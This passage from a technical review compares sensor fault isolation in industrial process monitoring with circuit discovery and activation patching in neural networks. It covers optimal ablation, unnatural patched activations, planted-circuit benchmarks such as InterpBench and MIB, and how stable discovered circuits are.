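where r is the replacement that RBC would choose for that measurement. The average over a data set is lowest when a is the average of r, which is zero for centred data. The best constant is therefore the sensor's normal average, as in mean ablation.

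Replacing a reading with a fixed constant avoids smearing when the healthy sensors are at their averages, because replacing their readings then changes nothing. It does not avoid smearing in general. In the earlier example of a plant running below average, replacing a healthy sensor's reading with zero lowered the SPE more than replacing the faulty sensor's reading did.

RBC's guarantee does not apply to optimal ablation on a network, because that guarantee depends on an index that is at its minimum in the fault-free state. Optimal ablation instead guarantees a score of zero for any component that the network ignores and for any component whose activation is the same on every input in the task. But a score of zero does not prove that a component has no role, since another component may carry the same information or compensate for its loss.

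The closest counterpart to RBC would be to find the best activation for each input separately. If the loss compares the result with the network's ordinary output, this is pointless, because the original activation already gives a loss of zero. Li and Janson suggest useful restricted versions, such as allowing only three constants and using the best one for each input. If the loss stays near zero, the component may just be sorting inputs into three categories.

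### Activations that the network never produces

A separate search for each input is riskier when its goal is a particular answer. Suppose a component's activation is always between −1 and 1, and the output is

a + 10 × (the amount by which a exceeds 2, if any).

On ordinary inputs, the second term is zero and the output equals a. A search for an activation that makes the output 5 finds a value of about 2.27, at which the second term contributes more than half of the output.

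RBC's search is less prone to this problem because the index it lowers measures abnormality, whereas a task loss has no term that penalizes abnormal activations. Fitting one constant to a data set allows fewer such solutions, but Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may still activate an unused mechanism. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity.

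Even without optimisation, a patch can create an unnatural activation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a geometric argument. Suppose all the normal activations of two neurons lie within a circle of radius 1, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are normal. Taking the first neuron's value from (1, 0) and the second's from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. The same can happen with nearly any shape except a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

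For many conclusions, unnatural activations are harmless if the difference has no effect on later layers. They are a problem when they affect the output through a route the network does not normally use. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, the network adds up three hidden units to get a score, and a positive score means class A. The third unit is inactive on every normal input. Researchers might try to turn a class B input into class A by adding the average difference between the classes. For one of the two class B inputs, this changes the score to 0.5, as expected for class A, but the entire score comes from the third unit.

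Grant and colleagues reduce the problem with a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to natural ones. In a small artificial network, the penalty cut the distance between the two by more than three quarters without reducing accuracy. They caution that a smaller distance does not rule out a hidden route.

### The dispute over misleading directions

Patching along a trained direction can create such a route, as in the earlier example of an activation made of two numbers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* reports a case in GPT-2 Small on the name task. Patching along a trained direction in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, although patching the whole layer slightly increased it. The effect fell to 13.5% after the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore. Patching along a direction in the running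 total that all layers share had an effect of 140.7%, which fell only to 127.5% after the same step.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. The MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. The original paper had argued that a smaller effect can still matter, because several components often share a task and each may shift the output only partway.

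Wu and colleagues also question the test, using the original paper's toy network. This network copies its input x into hidden units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and outputs unit 3 plus twice unit 2. Unit 3 carries the signal, but patching along an equal mixture of units 1 and 2 changes the output exactly as patching unit 3 does. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the part of unit 3's direction that doesn't affect the output leaves only 20% of the patching effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

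That calculation leaves the remaining vector with a length below one. The original test rescales it, and in this network the rescaled vector has the full effect. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, but here rescaling removes it. The misleading mixture also keeps its full effect after rescaling. The toy network therefore shows that the test can accept bad directions, but not that it rejects good ones.

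Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how readily training finds hidden routes. They added routes to four language models, made sure the routes stayed silent on every test prompt, and then trained patching directions to change the answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81% to 100% of the successful patches relied mainly on the added routes when these pushed individual units outside their normal range. On subject-verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% to 76%, depending on the model and the kind of route.

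Two common measures of distance from natural activations did not help identify these cases. On the pronoun task, patches that succeeded through an added route tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes. Penalizing unusual activity in later layers worked better. In GPT-2 Small, the penalty cut the share of successes that relied on the added routes from at least 98.5% to under 5%, but also slightly lowered the success rate. When Liu and Chen barred the training from using the genuine directions, nearly all the remaining successes still came from the added routes.

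Unmodified models rarely showed the same problem. With standard methods, at most 0.8% of successful patches relied on later units outside their normal range. But in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on subject-verb agreement did so when the training could not use the most obvious directions. Liu and Chen's check detected 80% to 94% of successes that used the more visible kinds of added route, but at most 2.6% of those in which each unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Hidden routes of the latter kind could therefore be more common than these results suggest.

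### Searching for a whole circuit

Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by keeping its components and ablating everything else. They call the circuit faithful if its output closely matches the full network's. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed GUIDED-AP, point out that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, both equal to 1. Setting either one to zero changes nothing, so both score zero, but setting both to zero removes the whole output. A circuit built from the highest-scoring components would leave out both.

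ACDC, the slower search mentioned earlier, takes some joint effects into account. It starts with the whole network and tests one connection at a time, permanently removing it if the loss rises by less than a chosen threshold. *CircuitKIT* (2026) ran a version that removes components, using GPT-2 Small and the name task. Finding and evaluating the circuit took 3,322 seconds, compared with 66 seconds for a method based on attribution patching.

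Another approach learns which connections to keep. Each connection k gets a mask αₖ between 0 and 1, and the component receiving it gets

αₖ × (original activation) + (1 − αₖ) × (replacement).

Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the loss low with as few connections as possible. Li and Janson's version stores a probability for each connection and samples masks from it. Most samples are 0 or 1 once training has settled, and the occasional values between them provide the gradients for updating the probabilities. On the name task with counterfactual ablation, the method found a circuit of 385 connections. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar loss had about twice as many.

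Learned masks also work with optimal ablation, because training can adjust the replacement constants along with the mask. ACDC would need new constants for every circuit it considered. Among circuits with 1,000 connections, the best under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling. Part of this advantage is expected, because the constants are trained to reduce the loss.

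*MechRL* (2026) trains a general search procedure once, to avoid repeating the search for every behaviour. Training takes about 600,000 runs of the network. The procedure then also works on behaviours it was not trained on, but ACDC still finds smaller circuits.

None of these methods is guaranteed to find the best circuit. The branch and bound search for faulty sensors could safely skip many sets of variables because adding a variable never reduced the distance it measured. But adding a component to a circuit can make it match the network better or worse. If the effects of two components cancel, a circuit can match the network with both or with neither, but not with only one.

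Researchers can test every combination of components when the group is small. Yavuz did this with groups of 12 neurons, which have 4,096 subsets, on riddles that take two steps of reasoning. One riddle leads from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the final answer, Scar. Copying the 12 activations from the question about the main character made the models prefer "Simba". Four neurons were enough in one model, while the other two needed seven and eight.

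In these groups, the sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation between subsets, although the combined effects were on average about a fifth smaller than the sums. This is good evidence that single-neuron scores can be useful in small groups, but Yavuz chose the neurons for their large effects, and whole circuits may behave differently.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

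In many of Yavuz's riddles, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on their own. Among the riddles whose answer the full group of neurons changed, this was true for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. It happened more often when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz treats that finding as exploratory.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows how ambiguous the explanation of even a tiny network can be. The network has two hidden layers of three units each and is trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Many different parts of the network compute XOR perfectly on their own, and each part has several valid interpretations.

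Results for larger networks are mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that differed in structure but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also found that reasonable choices in the analysis lead to different circuits, but those circuits were not interchangeable. On the name task, *CircuitKIT* gave one circuit a perfect faithfulness score of 1.000 although it contained none of the attention heads that earlier researchers identified. Another circuit contained 60% of those heads and scored 0.883.

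This resembles the limit on telling fault sets apart, where every pair of sensors in the three-sensor example explained the alarm equally well. Engineers can calculate that limit for sensors in advance from the matrix M, but nobody has an equivalent calculation for a large network. A tie also means something different for a network, because only one set of sensors is actually faulty, while a network may contain two mechanisms that can each perform the same function.

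A more demanding test can break some ties. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether circuits reproduce both a network's correct answers and its mistakes. On the name task with mean ablation, four circuits matched GPT-2 Small on more than 97% of the prompts it got right but on only 11% to 42% of those it got wrong. With optimal ablation, the circuit that researchers had worked out by hand matched practically all the correct answers but still only 10% of the errors.

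One possible reason is that errors are rare on this task, so they hardly affect the average loss. But rarity is not the whole explanation. On a set of science questions where 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors, a small circuit still matched 80% of the correct answers but only 54% of the errors.

The same researchers then searched for what the hand-made circuit was missing. They restored 63 more combinations of attention head and text position and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14% to 75%, while its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Comparing errors therefore distinguished two circuits that correct answers alone could hardly have separated, much as an extra sensor can distinguish two sets of faults that previously fitted the readings equally well.

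## Testing attributions against planted causes

To measure how often attributions identify the wrong part, researchers need cases where they already know the right one. Plant engineers create such cases by altering chosen readings. Neural network researchers create them by training a network to use a chosen circuit or, as in XAI-TRIS, by putting a known signal into the images.

### Altering normal measurements

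Earlier comparisons of contribution methods mostly reused one small simulated process. Fuentes-García and colleagues designed a broader test with three steps:

1. Take a measurement from normal operation and choose one, two or three variables at random.
2. Move all of them to the same distance χ from their averages, each keeping its original sign. A quadratic equation gives the χ at which either T² or the SPE reaches twice its alarm limit.
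3. Compute the contributions and the ratio

γ = (mean absolute contribution of the altered variables) / (mean absolute contribution of the others).

If γ is 1, the plot does not separate the two groups. A higher γ means that the altered variables stand out more.

The comparison covered ordinary contribution plots, RBC, a method called oMEDA that combines each reading with its residual, and a univariate score called U-Squared. U-Squared is x·|x|, the squared reading with its original sign, so it ranks variables by their distance from the average. The simulated data sets had 100 measurements of 10, 100 or 1,000 variables, with three levels of correlation and ten models for each combination. Each model kept either one component or enough components to capture 75% of the variance. The tests used 54,000 altered measurements in total.

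U-Squared had the highest ratios in most combinations of data shape and index. The exception was the SPE with 100 measurements of 100 variables, where contribution plots and RBC did better. In an analysis of variance, every factor except the level of correlation had a significant effect (p < 0.01). This fits the earlier four-sensor example, in which a weaker correlation left the smearing weights unchanged. With one retained component, RBC for T² always had a ratio of exactly 1, because all the variables tie.

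Two further data sets, a simulated yeast fermentation and computer network traffic, gave similar results. However, Fuentes-García and colleagues saw no practical difference between U-Squared, contribution plots and RBC for the network traffic. Like Van den Kerkhof and colleagues, they recommend isolating faults by looking at each variable alone.

The way they alter the readings favours this advice. Each index is an upward-opening parabola in χ, so if the starting measurement is within its limits, a single altered reading must end up further from its average than it started. The test therefore never produces a fault like the one in the five-thermometer example, where the error moved a reading from −1.5 to 0.5. For that fault, γ is 16 for the classic contribution and RBC but only 0.11 for U-Squared.

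The ratio also compares averages, so it can be high even when the ranking is wrong. In the three-sensor example with an error of 1.5 in sensor 1 and an ordinary reading of −1 from sensor 2, the RBCs are 2.21, 2.29 and 0.07. Sensor 2 is healthy but ranks first, and γ is still 1.9. With 1,000 variables, a few smeared bars would barely affect the average for the healthy variables.

### Control limits for contributions

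Even without a fault, some variables have larger average contributions than others. In the four-sensor example with two retained components, the classic SPE contributions average 0.05 for sensors 1 and 2 and 0.15 for sensors 3 and 4, which are less correlated with each other.

Westerhuis and colleagues allow for such differences by giving each contribution its own control limit. For the SPE, they apply the alarm-limit formula to the normal residuals of one variable at a time. For T², they leave out each normal batch in turn, compute its contributions, and set the limit at the mean of these contributions plus three standard deviations. They warn that the T² limits have no exact statistical significance.

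One test of the limits used a simulated rubber batch with an impurity present from the start. The summed T² contributions rose far above their limit from about time 40 of 200. Between times 45 and 60, the largest contributions came from latex density and conversion, both lower than usual. The impurity was hard to see earlier because normal batches vary widely at the start, so the limits there are high.

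Alcala and Qin derive similar limits for RBC but conclude that, because of smearing, the limits cannot identify the cause of a fault. The limits describe how a variable's contribution varies when the whole plant is normal, but after an alarm the engineer needs to know how a fault-free variable's contribution varies when another variable is faulty.

In the four-sensor example, the 99% limit for sensor 4's classic contribution is about 1, so sensor 4 gives a false positive 1% of the time in normal operation. If sensor 3 reads 3 units too high, sensor 4's residual shifts by −1.5. Assuming the normal residual is Gaussian with variance 0.15, sensor 4's false positive rate then rises to about 90%.

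Relative contributions address the uneven bars by dividing each contribution by its average in normal operation. For the SPE, this makes the classic contribution and RBC identical. RBC divides the squared residual by mᵢᵢ, but it divides the normal average by mᵢᵢ too, so the factor cancels. With S as the covariance matrix of normal data, both become

relative contribution of variable i = eᵢ² / (MSM)ᵢᵢ.

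The squared residual is still there, so relative contributions smear. They can also lose RBC's guarantee. In the three-sensor example, suppose the normal variances along the two discarded components, (2, −6, 3)/7 and (−3, 2, 6)/7, are 1 and 4. When sensor 1 reads 7 units too high, the results are:

| | Sensor 1 (faulty) | Sensor 2 (innocent) | Sensor 3 (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic contribution | 3.45 | 6.61 | 2.94 |
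| Average in normal operation | 0.82 | 1.06 | 3.12 |
| Relative contribution | 4.2 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

Sensor 2 ranks first again, although RBC without the rescaling gave the right answer. The guarantee still holds if all the discarded components have the same variance, because every RBC is then divided by the same number. It also holds for T², where the RBCs already have equal averages.

### Networks with a planted circuit

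Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, provide 86 small transformers with known circuits. For 85 of them, the starting point is a short program. A compiler called Tracr turns the program into a transformer that carries out the same steps, but most of the weights in such a network are zero, which makes it an unrealistic test. Gupta and colleagues therefore train a second network to follow the compiled one. They pair each working component of the compiled network with one in the new network and train for three things:

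- The new network gives the right answers.
- Replacing a paired component's activation with its value from another input has the same effect in both networks.
- Doing the same to an unpaired component leaves the output unchanged.

The third requirement defines a component as innocent if swapping its activation between the task's inputs does not affect the output. Unpaired components often did affect the output in networks trained with an earlier method that lacked this requirement. In the 16 networks used for the main evaluation, both kinds of swap gave the intended result on all the validation inputs.

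Training makes the unpaired components constant on the task's inputs, but the rest of the network may still depend on that constant, so setting one of these components to zero could change the output. Gupta and colleagues accept that the planted circuits may therefore not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They then ran five methods on the 16 networks and measured how often each ranked a circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit. Guessing would score 0.5. ACDC, the search based on exact patching, did significantly better than three of the others, including attribution patching. It did not differ significantly from EAP-IG, which averages gradients between the two inputs. Attribution patching may have done badly because the networks had very small gradients, possibly a side effect of training them until every swap test succeeded.

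*MIB* includes a network of this kind, trained on the name task, alongside ordinary language models. For the ordinary models it has no known circuit to compare with, so it measures faithfulness, defined as

f = (metric for the circuit − metric with everything ablated) / (metric for the full model − metric with everything ablated).

The metric is the difference between the scores of two competing answers. To avoid depending on one circuit size, *MIB* computes f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and takes the area between the resulting curve and 1. A distance of zero is best. These are some of the results for the name task:

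| Method | Planted circuit: ranking score (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, matched inputs | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned masks | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

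The random scores averaged 0.44 over three runs instead of the expected 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths on this single network may be due to chance.

Neither benchmark reports a false-positive rate, and one can't be calculated from a ranking score alone. It can be roughly estimated by assuming that the scores of circuit edges and other edges follow normal distributions with equal spread. At a ranking score of 0.81, a threshold low enough to find 80% of the circuit's edges would also include about 34% of the others. If 20 of 1,000 edges belonged to the circuit, the result would contain 16 correct edges and about 340 false ones. A stricter threshold would include fewer false edges but miss more of the circuit.

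The comparable figures for sensors come from Alcala and Qin's simulation. Among single faults detected by the SPE, a non-faulty sensor ranked first in 21.7% of cases with classic contributions and in 9.1% with RBC.

### From planted circuits to natural ones

A method's score on the planted network poorly predicted its score on GPT-2 Small. *MIB* reports both scores for ten methods, not counting the random control, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores is about zero. Without exact patching, which came last on the planted network and first on GPT-2, the correlation rises to about 0.35.

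The two columns measure different things on different networks, so comparing them is not a clean test of transfer. For example, attribution patching with mean activations ranked the planted edges well but had a poor distance on GPT-2, partly because *MIB* tests every circuit by patching from matched inputs, which favours methods that also search with matched inputs. Exact patching may have done badly on the planted network because the researchers ran it on fewer examples, as it was so slow. It also tests each edge alone, which can mislead when edges work together.

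Gupta and colleagues looked for more direct evidence that their networks are realistic. They ran ACDC on compiled, planted and ordinarily trained networks for 11 tasks, removed the components it rejected, and measured the remaining accuracy at different thresholds. The planted networks behaved more like the ordinary ones than the compiled networks did, and also had more naturally distributed weights. But the ordinary networks were small and trained on the same simple tasks, so the comparison provides little evidence about large language models that do many things at once.

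They describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis and argue that a method that cannot find these simple circuits will not give faithful results in the most advanced models. The results for exact patching and attribution patching make this less certain. Both did badly on some planted networks but well on GPT-2, and the small gradients suggest that training a network to contain a circuit can make the circuit hard to find. Failure on a planted network is therefore a reason to investigate a method, but not enough to reject it.

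Planted sensor faults have a similar limitation. Fuentes-García and colleagues altered readings directly so that their conclusions would not depend on one process, but they caution that such faults may not cover every type of failure. Faults that spread through a plant can be harder to trace. For example, all five methods tested in *ABIGX* did worse than guessing on the Tennessee Eastman process.

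Recent work on circuits has concentrated on natural models. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods that three teams entered in a competition based on *MIB*. One method resampled the training prompts many times and discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign. Its distance was between 0.01 and 0.08 on eight of the nine model-task combinations it was tested on. On the ninth, multiple-choice questions with Llama 3.1, its distance was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. None of the new methods has a score on the planted circuit, so it is unclear whether they find the right edges more often.

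### What a faithful circuit can leave out or include

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit produces the full model's preference between the two answers when everything outside the circuit has its replacement activation. A circuit can score 1 and still contain edges it doesn't need, since the full network itself scores exactly 1. Adding innocent edges therefore need not lower the score, and they count against a circuit only when it is compared with circuits of other sizes.

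Missing edges are harder to detect. *MIB* notes that it is infeasible to compute whether a circuit is complete without knowing the true one. Some researchers instead remove the circuit and check whether the rest of the network still performs the task. But removing part of a mechanism may be enough to stop it working, so a drop in performance does not prove that the circuit contains the whole mechanism.

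A circuit can also outperform the model it is supposed to explain. The competition's second measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, rewards circuits for favouring the correct answer. On the name task with GPT-2, an entry that averaged the scores of four methods reached 2.43, so its circuits favoured the correct name on average more than twice as strongly as the full model. Circuits can do this by leaving out components that work against the answer, such as the two GPT-2 heads that partly suppress the copied name. Those components may be the important ones for someone who wants to know why a model made a mistake.

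Because faithfulness is a ratio, it can also make a good circuit look bad on individual prompts. Suppose the answer's probability changes by 0.80 in the full model and 0.76 in the circuit. The circuit's unfaithfulness, the ratio's distance from 1, is 0.05. If the changes are 0.02 and 0.06 instead, they still differ by 0.04, but the unfaithfulness is 2. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) find in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that the most extreme values tend to occur when the full model's response is small, and they consider these values largely harmless.

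### Random networks

The random scores in *MIB* show how a circuit with no information behind it would perform. Almost any reasonable method beats them, so they are a weak control. Méloux and colleagues, who warned that interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of random networks, propose a stricter one that repeats the whole analysis on networks with random weights:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and measure how well the explanation fits. For a circuit, this could be its faithfulness.
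2. Replace the weights with random ones, apply the same method and measure the fit again. Do this B times.
3. Calculate p = (1 + number of random networks with an equal or better fit) / (B + 1).

If three of 99 random networks fit at least as well as the trained one, p is 0.04. If the explanation is no better than one from a random network, the chance that p is 0.05 or less is at most 5%. Researchers can therefore set the false-positive rate in advance, though reaching p = 0.01 requires at least 99 extra analyses.

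A low p in this test is evidence that the explanation depends on something the network learned, but not that its components are the right ones. A network with random weights usually cannot perform the task, so a circuit that contains half of the real mechanism and many edges that play no part in it could easily outperform that network. The control limits for contributions have the same weakness, since they compare a faulty plant with a fault-free one.

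### Scores that change with the prompts

A circuit should also stay the same when researchers repeat the analysis with similar prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters each. For each task, they drew 100 data sets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and used each to find a circuit. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of distinct edges across both circuits. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 0.33.

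They found substantial instability at every stage. Even the exact effect of patching one edge varied widely between prompts of the same kind, and gradient estimates added more variation. Choosing the top edges then turned small differences in scores into large differences between circuits. They recommend that researchers routinely resample their prompts and report how much the circuit changes.

Some of this variation comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path between the two inputs. CEAP, a method from Wu and colleagues, instead divides the path into steps, multiplies the gradient at each step by the activation's change during that step, and sums the products. This sum is called conductance.

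The difference matters when an activation changes unevenly. Suppose the output is y² + 0.8z, and as the input x moves from 0 to 1, y = x² and z = x. Patching y changes the output by 1, and patching z changes it by 0.8. EAP-IG's formula gives y only 0.67 and so ranks z first, because it gives too much weight to the early part of the path, where y hardly moves. Conductance gives the exact values, 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks branches correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, but most of a network does not have this form.

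The comparison of CEAP with EAP-IG used four sets of 1,000 prompts for each task and measured how much the circuits from each pair of sets overlapped. Across four GPT-2 and Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful.

Better formulas do not remove variation that comes from the model itself. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each prompt in a subject-verb agreement task. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to the sentence template. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. An unstable circuit may therefore mean that the model has several mechanisms rather than that the measurement is poor.

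Averaging can hide such mechanisms. An edge that raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average score of zero, even though it affects every prompt. The competition entry that discarded edges with unstable signs would probably remove it. If two templates use different sets of 100 edges with equal effects, the 100 edges with the highest average scores could contain half of each set and reproduce neither mechanism. Finding a circuit for each template separately avoids this problem, but a task can be phrased in countless ways, and Wu and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a circuit that covers them all.
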